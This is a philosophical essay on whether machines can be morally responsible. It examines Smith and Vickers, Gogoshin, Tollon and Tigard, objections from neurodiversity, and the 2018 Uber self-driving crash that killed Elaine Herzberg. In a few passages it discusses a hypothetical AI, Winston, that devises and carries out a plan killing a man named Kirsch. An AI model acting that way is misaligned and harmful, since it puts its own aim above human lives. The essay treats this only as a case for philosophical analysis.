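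Smith and Vickers set two conditions for a responsible machine. The moral community must be disposed to respond to it with reactive attitudes, and it must really have the core capacities, as other members generally do. People can react to something that lacks the capacities, as when someone resents a coffee table after banging a knee on it. Smith and Vickers also imagine a person with a severe but invisible developmental disability. Someone this person harms may feel resentment, but on learning of the disability will realise that the resentment was a mistake all along. They therefore reject the view that people's reactions settle who is responsible, and disagree with the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who would consider how people relate to machines instead of the machines' properties.

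It is less clear why the community's disposition should be a condition at all. Smith and Vickers say only that it is hard to imagine how a machine could be responsible if nobody was disposed to react to it. But prejudice might stop a community from reacting. In *The Distortions of Oppressive Praise*, Holroyd (2024) mentions an example Shoemaker considers, in which members of a community refuse to resent women and minorities. Their refusal would not make a woman any less responsible for telling a lie.

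In *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*, Heyndels describes a better way, developed with De Mesel, to combine the two ideas. A community's practices and natural facts about human beings together fix the criteria for being responsible, but they do not settle whether a particular individual meets them. A machine could then meet the criteria even if people felt nothing towards it.

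### Why Winston, the table and the psychopath fail

A coffee table is not an appropriate target of resentment because it has no will. Someone who bangs a knee on it may reasonably be annoyed, but the table cannot express ill will, as a mugger who hits the same knee does. Smith and Vickers think that weak AI, which imitates human behaviour but has no will, is in the same position as the table. Such a system might respond to someone's anger very convincingly, but it would still be a mistake to resent it or be grateful to it.

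Somebody may still be to blame for what a weak AI does. Smith and Vickers say that if the system is merely an extension of its programmers, the harm expresses the quality of the programmers' will. If it is a black box whose makers could not predict or explain its behaviour and were not negligent, nobody is responsible, and the case falls into the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

"Exempt" may be the wrong word for something without a will. Hieronymi's book uses "excuse" in a technical sense that covers discovering that something is only a puppet. Heyndels objects that an excuse leaves the demand for good will in place, and nobody keeps demanding good will from a puppet. Smith and Vickers call weak AI exempt, but they would gladly say instead that it never needed an exemption, like a table or an alarm clock. That description seems better, because people exempt a small child from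 demands they would otherwise make, and they would never make such demands of a table.

Smith and Vickers say that Winston is not morally responsible because it lacks the interpersonal attitudes that responsibility requires. But unlike a table, Winston has an aim, works out how to achieve it, and chooses a plan that kills Kirsch. This would have interested Strawson, because he counted indifference among the things people resent, and Winston's plan gives Kirsch's life no weight. Smith and Vickers could answer that a table gives it no weight either, and that indifference is only an offence in someone who was able to care. This is plausible, but it suggests that Winston lacks the ability to care, and not necessarily a will.

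The psychopath is a harder case, since psychopaths clearly have aims and act on them. Smith and Vickers say that psychopaths can often pass as full members of the moral community but lack empathy, a statistically ordinary capacity. People who recognise someone as a psychopath may still be angry with him, and would probably punish him, but they take the objective attitude towards his wrongdoing. Smith and Vickers use the case to argue that someone can seem to have the core capacities without having them.

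The example assumes that psychopaths lack the capacity for empathy, which is much less certain than Smith and Vickers suggest. Psychopaths often act with a striking lack of concern for their victims, but the experimental evidence is mixed, and some studies suggest that they make fairly normal moral judgements. Their emotional capacities may be impaired without being absent. With evidence this inconsistent, it is risky to conclude even that their responsibility is reduced.

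The law generally treats psychopaths as responsible. They usually cannot plead insanity, because they appear to have the knowledge and understanding that matter under the M'Naghten Rules, the traditional legal test. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* argues that courts should find them not guilty by reason of insanity or something similar, and confine them in secure facilities for management and treatment rather than retribution. This is close to making Strawson's objective attitude a legal policy. Shoemaker takes a position in between. He thinks disdain for a psychopath's character is appropriate but anger at him is not, because his empathy is deficient. On that view, psychopaths are responsible in the sense of attributability but not accountable, and one could perhaps say the same of Winston.

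Smith and Vickers's reasoning also has a gap, because empathy is not one of their three core capacities. They include it because it is statistically ordinary, but so is eyesight, and nobody thinks blindness excludes a person from the moral community. They need to show that one of the three capacities depends on empathy. The most likely candidate is the capacity to see another person's resentment as a demand. But someone might understand that another person is demanding better treatment, and why, without sharing any of that person's distress.

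### If machines without a will became the majority

If the standard is what is statistically ordinary, it might change as the population changes. Smith and Vickers consider a future in which weak AI takes part in most morally important decisions. AI was already sorting large pools of job applications when they wrote, and they expected fully autonomous cars to make life-and-death decisions constantly. The capacities of weak AI might then become ordinary, and weak AI would count as responsible after all.

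They reply that people already interact with many beings outside the moral community, and that an increase in their number would not require letting them in. If 55% of the world's population were three or younger, it would still be wrong to blame a three-year-old for murder. A society with a lot of weak AI would probably need new norms and policies, but a policy can cover something that is not responsible for anything.

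The verdict on the three-year-olds is surely right, but it fits awkwardly with the idea that Smith and Vickers borrowed. Hieronymi says that standards can shift with the population, and suggests that they do in elementary school classrooms and homes for people with impaired memory. Smith and Vickers avoid this result by counting only members of the moral community when they ask what is ordinary, so they must decide who the members are before applying the test. They acknowledge that this may look circular, and answer that human beings are the paradigm members and only the status of machines is in question. This is reasonable, but the argument then rests on a prior judgement about human beings, and the statistics matter much less than the paper's title suggests.

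Hieronymi's own account allows a better reply. She follows Strawson in identifying a community's demands with its members' readiness to feel resentment and the like. Weak AIs have no such readiness, so a million of them would add nothing to the community's demands. A society of only weak AIs might be very orderly, but it would have to keep order by other means, such as surveillance and sanctions. Hieronymi believes that, for Strawson, a society that relied only on such means would not be recognisably human.

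A majority of machines that did have a will would be more troubling, and Smith and Vickers do not discuss it. As Heyndels explains Hieronymi's view, people would expect more of each other if human enhancement improved their memory and attention. If most members of the community were machines that never forgot a promise or lost their temper, ordinary human beings might be in the position that drunk people are in now. The machines might stop resenting humans, who are the paradigm members of the moral community but could end up exempt from it.

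### Telling a will from an imitation

Another objection is that the theory is useless in practice, because nobody can look inside a machine to see whether it has a will or is only an excellent mimic. Smith and Vickers reply that people cannot look inside their neighbours either. Any neighbour might be a philosophical zombie, which behaves just like a person but has no inner experience, yet people still hold their neighbours responsible. Policies and social norms for machines will likewise have to refer to observable features. Smith and Vickers think a theory is still useful because it encourages healthy scepticism. Without a theory, people might treat everything that seems responsible as if it were. Smith and Vickers also warn against assuming that no machine could be responsible.

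However, Smith and Vickers don't think people should judge machines by the same observations they use for other humans. They suggest following the example of octopus researchers. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived about 600 million years ago. Octopuses are often regarded as highly intelligent, but they perceive the world so differently that it is hard even to test their intelligence. For example, the best explanation of how they change colour is that they can see with their skin. Smith and Vickers think AI is similarly alien, since it receives a photograph pixel by pixel. By their account, octopus researchers ascribe a human-like capacity to an octopus only when nothing else could explain its behaviour. Smith and Vickers recommend the same rule for machines.

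The comparison has a serious weakness, because a language model, unlike an octopus, has learned how to behave from human writing. If it writes a remorseful letter, that can always be explained by its having learned what remorseful letters are like. Under the octopus rule, such a system could never qualify by what it wrote, even if it had a will. Investigators would need other evidence, such as how it works internally or whether it makes amends when doing so frustrates its other goals.

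Smith and Vickers find a similar fault in a rival proposal by John Sullins, who suggested in 2006 that a robot's behaviour is intentional if it is so complex that people are forced to explain it by a predisposition or intention to do good or harm. They object that nothing could force people to do this while competing explanations are available. But their own rule requires that there be no competing explanation, and there nearly always is one. Asking which explanation is best would be more workable and closer to how people judge each other. Smith and Vickers seem to accept this approach in their conclusion, where they call for a careful study of "the best explanations of the AI actions". They describe themselves there as pessimists about settling the matter by reflection alone, and think people can find out whether machines are responsible only by interacting with them in situations with real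 moral stakes.

### Machines that fit neither definition

Much of the paper's conclusion follows from its definitions. Weak AI has no will, and something with no will cannot express ill will, so weak AI cannot be responsible. Anyone who accepts Strawson's framework has to agree, whatever we discover about machines. The positive half of the conclusion follows almost as directly, since a strong AI with the core capacities has what responsibility requires under the theory. An opponent could more usefully dispute the claim that being artificial makes no moral difference, or the claim that the capacities must include emotion. Smith and Vickers require emotion because they think reactive attitudes consist partly of emotions, so an attitude without emotion would not be resentment. Whether emotion requires consciousness is a separate question.

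The definitions also assume that an inner life and a will always go together, since strong AI has an inner life and weak AI lacks a will. A mouse presumably feels pain and fear, but nobody thinks it treats people with contempt. Conversely, a machine might have settled aims, give people's interests some weight in its plans, sometimes override those interests, and feel nothing. It would not be strong AI, because it would have no inner life, but it might well have a will, in which case it would not be weak AI either. Acme, the imaginary chemical company that makes amends without feeling guilty, raises the same difficulty.

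Winston seems to belong in this gap. Because Winston lacks interpersonal attitudes, Smith and Vickers deny that it is strong AI, but their definition of strong AI mentions only behaviour and an inner life. Elsewhere they say that a strong AI "with the right emotional capacities" may be responsible, which implies that a strong AI could lack them. A machine with a rich inner life but no capacity for resentment or guilt would then be strong AI and still exempt. They never explicitly call Winston weak AI, and it is not obvious that a system that devises a murder plot and puts it into action lacks a will.

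A machine could also have everything that membership requires except human-like behaviour. It might care how others treat it and how it treats them, but show this in ways that people cannot read. Such a machine would not be strong AI, because strong AI behaves indistinguishably from normal agents, and people would not be disposed to resent or thank it. Yet its treatment of others would still express good or ill will, which is what mattered to Strawson. The octopus comparison suggests that Smith and Vickers would want to admit such a machine once researchers had learned to understand it, but they would have to drop the behavioural part of their definition to do so.

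It would therefore be better to ask which capacities a particular system has than whether it is strong or weak. That would also allow for partial cases, as Smith and Vickers do when they ask, at the end of the paper, whether AIs can be moral agents, "full or marginal".

### The objection from neurodiversity

Smith and Vickers apply their standard to human beings as well as machines. They say that people frequently interact with adults who have "diminished or altered mental and social capacities" but do not take them to be members of the moral community. Many philosophers of disability and neurodiversity would see this as a sign that the standard is flawed. Neurodiversity is the idea that differences in how people's minds work, such as autism, are part of human variation and not necessarily defects.

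Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) examines Deborah Barnbaum's argument in *The Ethics of Autism* that autistic people are deficient as moral agents because they lack empathy, which moral agency requires. Barnbaum goes as far as excluding them from the moral community. Critical Neurodiversity replies that the evidence for the deficit is shaky, and that autistic and non-autistic people struggle to understand each other, which the autistic sociologist Damian Milton calls the "double empathy problem". Various studies have found that autistic people socialise better with each other than non-autistic people do with them. If difficulty in understanding a different kind of mind limits someone's moral agency, it limits the majority's too. Anyone who looks only for what is statistically ordinary will overlook the majority's difficulty.

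The argument about psychopaths has the same form as Barnbaum's, with a different group in the first premise. Someone who accepts it for psychopaths but rejects it for autistic people needs to explain the difference, which is harder because the evidence about psychopaths' empathy is uncertain.

Holroyd raises a more general problem for theories that draw the conditions of responsibility from existing practices, since oppressive norms distort those practices. Her examples are of praise. Stella Young, who was disabled, lost count of the strangers who called her brave or inspirational, as if getting up in the morning were an achievement. Their praise reflected low expectations of disabled people, not any courage she had shown. A philosopher who studied such a practice to learn what people are responsible for would probably repeat its mistakes. Holroyd thinks the distortion may even extend to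 who counts as a responsible agent.

How much this damages a theory depends on the role the theory gives to practice. If a community's norms determine who is responsible, much as the fashion world determines what is fashionable, then Young really did deserve praise for getting up, which is absurd. If practice is only evidence of some independent property, it is poor evidence under oppressive conditions. Smith and Vickers face both problems. They can say that an individual is wrong about whether someone has the relevant capacities, but they can't easily say that the community has the wrong standard, because they identify the relevant capacities by looking at the actual community.

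Other critics doubt that the standard describes a natural fact. Tremain (2024) argues in *When Moral Responsibility Theory Met My Philosophy of Disability* that theories of moral responsibility help to produce and legitimize injustice towards disabled people. Biopolitical Philosophy points out that disabled people are much less likely than others to have a job and much more likely to be in prison or in hospital against their will, and says that Strawson mistook this kind of forced exclusion for a natural incapacity. If that is right, a survey of the community's ordinary members partly reflects whom the community has allowed in.

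Defenders of a capacity test can answer much of this if they stop relying on what is ordinary. Hieronymi has moved some way in this direction. She now considers the term "exemption" misleading and sometimes dangerous, and she describes an incapacity as applying across a certain range of behaviour. It might then be inappropriate to resent someone with a disorder of impulse control for a sudden outburst, but entirely appropriate to resent them for a carefully planned fraud. She also thinks that people can criticise their society's standards by appealing to ideals such as equality. In her view, it makes no sense to refuse to accept natural limits on memory, but a society can overcome its members' limited capacity to respect a subjugated group, and reformers have reason to demand that it does.

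*Moral Appraisal for Everyone* (2021) offers a possible replacement for the ordinary standard, which is to judge an agent by whether she responds to the reasons she can reasonably be expected to respond to. An autistic man who misses a hint that his friend is upset need not have shown her any disregard, if he could not reasonably have been expected to notice it. He has shown disregard if she told him plainly and he ignored her. This standard still explains why people should not resent a baby for throwing food, without measuring anyone against a typical adult.

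It will not satisfy critics who think that responsibility does not depend on individual capacities at all. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies* (2025) reports that disabled philosophers are questioning whether responsibility is an individual capacity rather than something relational or structural. Relational views differ greatly in what they would imply for machines. Eva Kittay bases moral personhood on interdependence, vulnerability and emotional ties, so a machine that nobody could hurt would have little claim to it. According to Biopolitical Philosophy, some Indigenous feminists find responsibility in networks of kinship and reciprocity that include rivers and landscapes. Such networks might also include machines.

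A standard of reasonable expectations would make it easier for some machines to join the moral community. They would not need a typical human's emotional make-up, as long as they could understand people's reasonable demands and respond out of regard for those people. A machine without a will would still not qualify. The neurodiversity objection does not help it, because that objection relies heavily on disabled people's own accounts of their agency, which philosophers have often ignored. Biopolitical Philosophy recommends asking disabled people for these accounts. Nobody can find out whether Winston has a will in this way, since a good enough mimic would give the same answer.

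## The self-driving car and lower standards of responsibility

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. Smith and Vickers would say that the car was not responsible, because it had no will and no emotions. Other philosophers who start from Strawson set much lower standards, under which a self-driving car might be responsible for some of what it does, though perhaps not the Uber car.

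The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

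The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, because the company was worried about false alarms and expected the operator to step in. Uber had also programmed it not to brake as hard as it could if this would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB identifies causes but does not assign blame. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had switched off the collision warning and emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the safety drivers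 in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### The responsibility gap and the retribution gap

We can easily find people to blame for Herzberg's death. But suppose the car had carried no operator, its makers had tested it carefully for years, and it had misjudged her path because of something unforeseeable it had learned from its training data. Matthias saw a responsibility gap in cases like this. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* sets out the reasoning behind the debate. Designers and users are responsible for what a machine does only if they have some control over its behaviour or knowledge of it. Some realistic machines are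 so autonomous that nobody has enough of either. The machines cannot be responsible themselves, so nobody is responsible, however severe the harm.

Philosophers dispute whether responsibility gaps exist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), for example, denies that autonomous AI creates one. Strawsonian machine compatibilism bears on the assumption that the machine itself cannot be responsible. If that assumption is false, there may be no gap, because the car itself could be held responsible.

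John Danaher described the retribution gap in 2016. Many people want to see a wrongdoer suffer for what he did, and they expect the law to satisfy that wish in an orderly way. If a robot causes a death and no human deserves punishment for it, the wish has no proper target. According to *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024), Danaher worries that the public would then lose trust in the rule of law. One of the two gaps can remain when the other is closed. If a manufacturer agreed in advance to compensate every victim, that would settle who has to pay, but a bereaved family might still want someone punished.

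Danaher and Dina Babushkina also fear that people in this position will look for a scapegoat. Vasquez is not a clear example, because the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also found that people typically lose attention when they supervise a machine that usually works, and that Uber had done too little to prevent this. It is fair to ask how the blame should have been divided between her and Uber.

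In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a sufficiently senior person accept responsibility in advance for everything military robots do, even things that person did not cause. A car company's chief executive could sign a similar agreement for self-driving cars. The executive could then be punished, but a Strawsonian should doubt that resentment would be appropriate. Agreeing to take the blame for a wrong is different from committing it, and an executive who signs in good faith and takes every precaution has shown the victim no ill will or indifference.

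In 2021 Gogoshin dismissed the retribution gap on other grounds. She regards the urge to retaliate as morally suspect, so she doesn't think a society needs to give it a target. The responsibility gap matters more to her argument, because she thinks some robots could fill it themselves.

### Gogoshin's argument from practice

Gogoshin starts, as Strawson does, with the ways people actually hold each other responsible, and asks what capacity these practices pick out. Philosophers usually assume it is the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them. She thinks it is something more modest, because people can neither observe each other's reasons nor do much to change them directly.

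Gogoshin points out that people mostly ask for someone's reasons after he has done wrong, hardly ever after he has behaved well, and that what they hear is often a rationalisation made up afterwards. A man who helps a stranger to impress onlookers will probably get the same thanks as a man who helps out of kindness. Even when nobody thanks him, he can infer from the absence of blame that he has behaved acceptably. People also need to be confident before they blame someone. A serious inquiry into his upbringing and circumstances would soon destroy that confidence, so they settle for what is obvious.

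Her claim about how blame changes people is more surprising. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move, but stays at a sports bar to see the end of the match. The friend finds out and resents it. The resentment is unpleasant for the man, and gives him a reason to keep his promises in future. But he already had a moral reason to keep this one, and would have had it even if the friend had never found out. As an adult, he presumably knew that. So the resentment has given him an incentive to keep his promises, and may have given him a new duty to apologise, but it has not taught him why promises matter.

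Gogoshin concludes that blame influences people largely by conditioning them. Parents reward and punish small children long before the children can grasp why an action is wrong, and the habits remain after the rewards and punishments stop. Friends, colleagues and courts do much the same to adults, and in this sense "we are programming one another". Some people come to act directly on moral reasons, which Gogoshin calls moral autonomy. She values this highly but thinks it comes from other sources, such as a good education, which not everybody gets.

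If she is right, our practices require only the capacity to follow moral norms reliably. A robot might have this capacity if engineers could program the norms into it or it could learn them from data. Gogoshin leaves it to engineers to settle whether this is possible. She adds that humans must be sensitive to approval and disapproval to learn the norms, but that a robot could come to follow them in some other way. A robot that reliably followed them would be morally responsible. It would also be a member of the moral community, since she takes Strawson to hold that the community's members are the responsible agents.

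She also appeals to an essay Strawson published in 1961, the year before he gave his lecture on resentment. There he suggests that one might begin by treating morality as the observance of rules without which no society could exist. A robot that keeps such rules supports cooperation as much as a person who keeps them. However, Strawson calls this "a minimal interpretation of morality". It leaves out the subject of the lecture, people's attitudes toward each other, which can be contemptuous even when everyone keeps the rules.

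Gogoshin answers the worry about programming with a version of machine compatibilism. If conditioning is a kind of programming, then humans are programmed too, though weakly enough that they can change course. She reports Benjamin Matheson's argument that a sufficiently complex robot would also be only weakly programmed. She also uses Susan Wolf's example of a person so kind that she is incapable of cruelty. This person deserves praise for acting well even though she cannot help it.

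Two other philosophers had already drawn conclusions about robots from the fact that people cannot see into each other's minds. In 2009 Coeckelbergh argued that agency and responsibility are "virtual", meaning that people ascribe them according to how others appear. He thought people should judge robots by their appearance and performance too, since they already judge humans, and sometimes animals, this way. In 2019 he assumed, at least for the purposes of *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, that only humans can be responsible agents. In 2020 Danaher defended ethical behaviourism, a view about moral status, which is whether something matters morally for its own sake. If the ability to suffer gives a being moral status, and a robot behaves just as suffering beings do, Danaher thinks we ought to treat the robot as having that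 status, because behaviour is the only evidence we ever have that others can suffer.

Gogoshin accepts Danaher's claims about evidence but not his conclusion about how people ought to treat robots. People who followed it might waste resources on machines that can give nothing back, and a machine that imitated pain could lure a kind person into a trap. Her own argument does not depend on how a robot looks or on whether people respond to it as they would to a person. A delivery van with no face could qualify if it followed the rules for delivery vans, and an android that broke its promises would not qualify even if it were charming.

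### Whether the car had the capacity

In 2021 Gogoshin cited self-driving cars as a reason for optimism. They could already operate fairly reliably in situations that matter morally, and so, she wrote, one could say they had the competence responsibility requires. The Tempe car is a poor example because its software could not reliably predict where someone crossing the road would go, and not hitting such a person is one of the most basic things expected of a driver. Gogoshin holds that adults who constantly break moral norms lack the capacity for responsible agency, even though other people treat them as if they had it. The same must be true of a car that would repeat its mistake whenever the same conditions arose.

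Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's movement history when its classification changed. Fortune reported that the company told the NTSB the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. On Gogoshin's standard, an update like this could help make a machine responsible. But it seems to do so by removing the failures anyone would want to hold the machine responsible for. If a car does fail, a critic can say that it evidently lacked the capacity in those conditions and so was not responsible for the failure.

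A compatibilist has a reply to this, because the same puzzle arises about people. Vasquez was able to watch the road even though she looked at her phone. If determinism is true, she was always going to look at it in exactly those circumstances, but she had a general capacity to watch the road that she would have used in many slightly different ones. Similarly, a car that stops for pedestrians a hundred thousand times and fails once, because of an unusual pattern of reflections, has a general capacity to stop for them. Gogoshin can therefore say that the car was a responsible agent when it failed.

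It is still hard to see why the car's failure would count as a wrong rather than a malfunction. People who blame Vasquez think she gave too little weight to the danger to others and too much to her phone. The car had no such distraction, and misreading a reflection doesn't show how much weight it gave to anyone. Gogoshin deliberately sets a standard that leaves out this difference, which Strawson's theory was meant to explain.

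### Behaviour as evidence of a will

People may judge each other by behaviour because it is their best evidence of something else, such as intentions. Doctors similarly diagnose most illnesses from symptoms and tests, although an illness is not the same thing as its symptoms. Gogoshin has shown that the evidence from behaviour is often poor and that people are careless with it, but they may still be trying to find out about each other's intentions.

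Strawson's excuses suggest that reactive attitudes are responses to people's intentions. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, imagines a plane passenger, Liana, whose neighbour makes eye contact, smirks and pours his drink on her. Liana can only see what he does, but she resents the intention that his smirk reveals. If she learned that a condition had made his face twitch and his hand jerk, she would still be wet, but she would have no reason to resent him.

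Gogoshin might reply that people look into motives only after wrongdoing, and that this affects how they decide on a punishment more than how they first react. But that is when people consider excuses. The first flash of anger may well respond to behaviour alone, but Strawson was interested in what makes resentment appropriate, and people withdraw it when they learn that they misread what happened. Suppose the camera inside the Tempe car had shown that Vasquez was looking down because she had fainted. She would have failed to brake in the same way, but nobody would have thought she deserved prosecution. Gogoshin herself writes that people base their confidence in someone's guilt partly on "our perception of their quality of will", and even a superficial or mistaken perception of this kind is still a perception of the will.

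If we consider only how the car functioned, it has some surprisingly good excuses. One of Strawson's examples of an excuse is "He didn't know", and the software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car's behaviour in the last 1.2 seconds is harder to excuse. A human driver who realised that he was about to hit a woman, and chose not to brake hard because braking could no longer prevent the collision, would show appalling indifference to how badly he hurt her. The car did nearly the same thing. Yet almost anyone who learns why will stop being angry with the car and turn to Uber, whose staff chose this design and relied on a single operator to make up for it. They may have had reasons, since a car that brakes violently at every false alarm is also dangerous, though the NTSB concluded that the design increased the risk. Whether or not those reasons were good, people look for the will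 behind the car's behaviour and find it in the company.

Guide dogs raise a further problem for Gogoshin. A guide dog learns by conditioning to meet the expectations of its role, and does so reliably, yet nobody thinks it is morally responsible. She could reply that a dog follows too few moral norms to qualify, but she requires a robot only to meet the expectations of its own social role, and a self-driving car's role is hardly wider than a guide dog's. The natural explanation for why the dog is not responsible is that it does not understand what it owes to the person it leads. Gogoshin cannot give that explanation, because she says our practices cannot detect understanding.

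She also argues that a more demanding standard would exclude many human beings, since plenty of people keep the rules mainly because they are afraid of being caught. This would be a serious problem if responsibility required people to act from moral reasons. But a more demanding theory needs to require only that they be able to. Most people who obey the speed limit for fear of a fine can see that speeding endangers children, so the theory would not exempt them from responsibility, even if their motives are poor.

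Gogoshin's account is more convincing about what a community can enforce. A liberal society can require people to keep their promises, but it probably shouldn't try to require the right motives. If a machine follows the same rules, there is a good case for letting it drive, deliver or trade alongside people. But this is a case for trusting the machine with a role, which people can do without holding it morally responsible, as they do with a lift.

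### Responsible but never blamed

Gogoshin raises a problem for her own view. If a robot caused a mass killing, people might see no point in blaming or punishing it, and would look for the humans behind it. She asks how anyone can call an agent responsible if they would never blame it, especially when the criteria for responsibility are supposed to come from the practice of blaming.

Gogoshin first replies with the philosopher Angela Smith's distinction between whether someone is culpable and whether it is appropriate for others to actively blame him. The two differ in many human cases. A liar may be in no position to blame another liar, and it would be cruel to reproach a dying man for an old insult. But in these cases the person did something blameworthy, which someone with better standing, or at a better time, could properly have resented. If no one could ever appropriately resent a robot,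 whatever it did, it is in the position Strawson calls exemption. Gogoshin can abandon Strawson's link between being responsible and being an appropriate target of resentment, but her argument started from it.

She next replies by questioning blame itself. She thinks that people who blame a wrongdoer usually credit him with a power to do otherwise that nobody has. If we justified blame by its results instead of by what wrongdoers deserve, robots might be rather good candidates for it. Engineers could build a robot so that people's negative reactions made it less likely to repeat what it had done. It could also make amends in ways too dangerous for a human. Its responsibility for the future might therefore be greater than ours in some respects.

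Uber's changes after the crash show how such reform would probably go. The company made the software remember an object's movements and let the car brake as hard as the system permits, even when braking could only make a collision less severe. One would want the same changes from a remorseful driver, and these were probably more dependable than a driver's good resolutions. But engineers made them after reviews of the crash and the NTSB's findings, and nobody had to reproach the car. If responsibility only means that correction works, then any machine that a software update can correct is responsible. That view of responsibility is close to the position of Strawson's "optimists" and open to the same complaint.

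The objection Gogoshin takes most seriously is that blame is a form of communication. According to Coleen Macnamara, someone is a proper recipient of blame only if he can respond by feeling guilt and expressing it in amends. A robot might make amends, but the person who blamed it would probably regard its guilt as a performance. Gogoshin answers that people already fail to get what they want from many human wrongdoers, including some who are struggling with addiction, mental disorder or poverty. For these cases, Gogoshin argues, society needs "alternative accountability structures", institutions that help wrongdoers meet their obligations or meet them on their behalf, and that look after the people they have wronged. These institutions could do the same when the wrongdoer is a robot.

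The proposal is sensible, and compensation funds already work somewhat like this, but it gives little support to the claim that robots are responsible. A man who is too ill or too poor to make amends may still feel guilty, and may recover enough to put things right. If he is so ill that he cannot understand what he did, Strawson would say that he is exempt, however well an institution looks after his victims. An institution that acts on a robot's behalf may be very useful to the victims, but it would be useful for the same reason if a tree had fallen on their house.

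In her later paper, from 2024, Gogoshin instead assumes that AI systems cannot deserve blame, or be responsible if responsibility consists in being the target of attitudes such as resentment. She accepts that responsibility gaps arise, but denies that they are new or that they threaten much of value, because blaming people works badly anyway. One of her examples, taken from the philosopher Bruce Waller, is Toyota. The company used to fire assembly workers for mistakes, so the workers hid defects, and the cars were notoriously bad. When it began to treat mistakes as problems with the whole system and to thank workers who reported them, quality improved enormously. Waller says that air traffic control cut its error rate in the same way.

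The NTSB works on a similar principle. Its regulations forbid it to investigate in order to determine liability, and the law bars claimants from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. After investigating the Tempe crash, it made recommendations to Uber, Arizona and the federal government that would have been equally useful whether or not anyone was guilty. So Gogoshin seems right that much of what people want after a disaster does not require blame. But she has given up the idea that robots fill the responsibility gap, and if we can do without blame, we also have less reason to want machines to be fit to be blamed.

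### Tigard's partial responsibility

Gogoshin's 2021 paper sets a single, low threshold for moral responsibility. Tigard, in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), judges a machine separately on attributability, answerability and accountability. In his use of Shoemaker's distinction, attributability depends on an agent's character, answerability on its judgements about what to do, and accountability on its regard for others.

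The distinction is useful because people who argue about the responsibility gap often have different kinds of responsibility in mind. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* observes that Robert Sparrow, writing about military robots in 2007, was mainly asking whether a machine could deserve punishment, while Maximilian Kiener is concerned with the obligation to explain and justify one's actions. A self-driving car might conceivably meet part of that obligation while being unable to deserve punishment.

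Tollon goes through the same three kinds and concludes that existing AI systems are exempt from all of them, so the objective attitude is fitting. He begins with the anger that bystanders naturally feel when a self-driving car hurts someone. They may at first direct it at a driver, but when they discover that there isn't one, their anger has no target. He thinks this experience matters for how well a society functions, even if philosophers can show that, strictly speaking, there is no responsibility gap.

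The attitudes that go with attributability are admiration and disdain. People might call one company's cars aggressive and another's timid, and these descriptions could be accurate and useful. Tollon would not count them as judgements of character, because character in Shoemaker's sense consists in what an agent cares about and is committed to. A car cares about nothing, and any values it seems to stand for are those of its designers. A looser idea of attributability, on which a program can be called cautious, would apply to the car, but it would also apply to a knife that someone calls sharp.

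The attitudes relevant to answerability are pride and regret about a decision. Tollon distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a system arrived at its output, from a justification, which appeals to standards outside the system to show that the output was acceptable. The Tempe car's records explained its behaviour very well. Investigators could list what it had detected, how it had classified it and what it had planned to do, often to within a tenth of a second, while Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". But the justification had to come from Uber, because nobody could ask the car whether it was acceptable to wait a second before braking.

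Tigard proposes a weaker notion, "technological answerability", a system's capacity to recognise people's demands for answers and respond to them. Tollon gives the example of a viewer who asks Netflix why it recommended a series and gets a simple reply. He thinks such answers might satisfy people psychologically without making the system responsible, and warns that companies could use them to gloss over ethical problems in a design. *Should Care Robots Answer?* counts sincerity and an orientation towards moral standards among the requirements of answerability, and Netflix's reply does not meet them. A machine that could discuss whether its conduct was justified, and change it when it lost the argument, would come much closer to meeting them, and Tollon's distinction does not rule out such a machine.

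Tollon's argument about accountability resembles the one about the coffee table. He admits that he gets angry with his phone when it stops him buying running shoes. But the anger relevant to accountability involves a complaint that someone failed to consider other people's interests, and he says that existing systems cannot weigh interests at all. Such anger at them is therefore unfitting, though he notes that people may still feel it after they realise this.

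Tollon limits these verdicts, published in 2022, to the systems of that time. He leaves open whether an AI could ever be conscious and says that his argument does not depend on the answer. His conclusion therefore counts against the present-day claim as it stood in 2022 but has little bearing on the possibility claim. Even its force against the present-day claim depends largely on what weighing interests means. Engineers can program a car to choose the path with the lowest expected injury to everyone nearby, so that its calculations include the pedestrian's interests as well as the passenger's. Tollon would presumably say that the engineers had done the weighing. That is a reasonable description of a fixed formula, but it becomes less convincing the more the machine works out for itself what is at stake and for whom.

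### Champagne's objection and Tigard's reply

Tigard's proposal depends partly on how far responsibility is response-dependent. He describes a spectrum between the view that responsibility depends on our responses and the view that it is an objective property we try to detect through our responses. He declines to choose either end.

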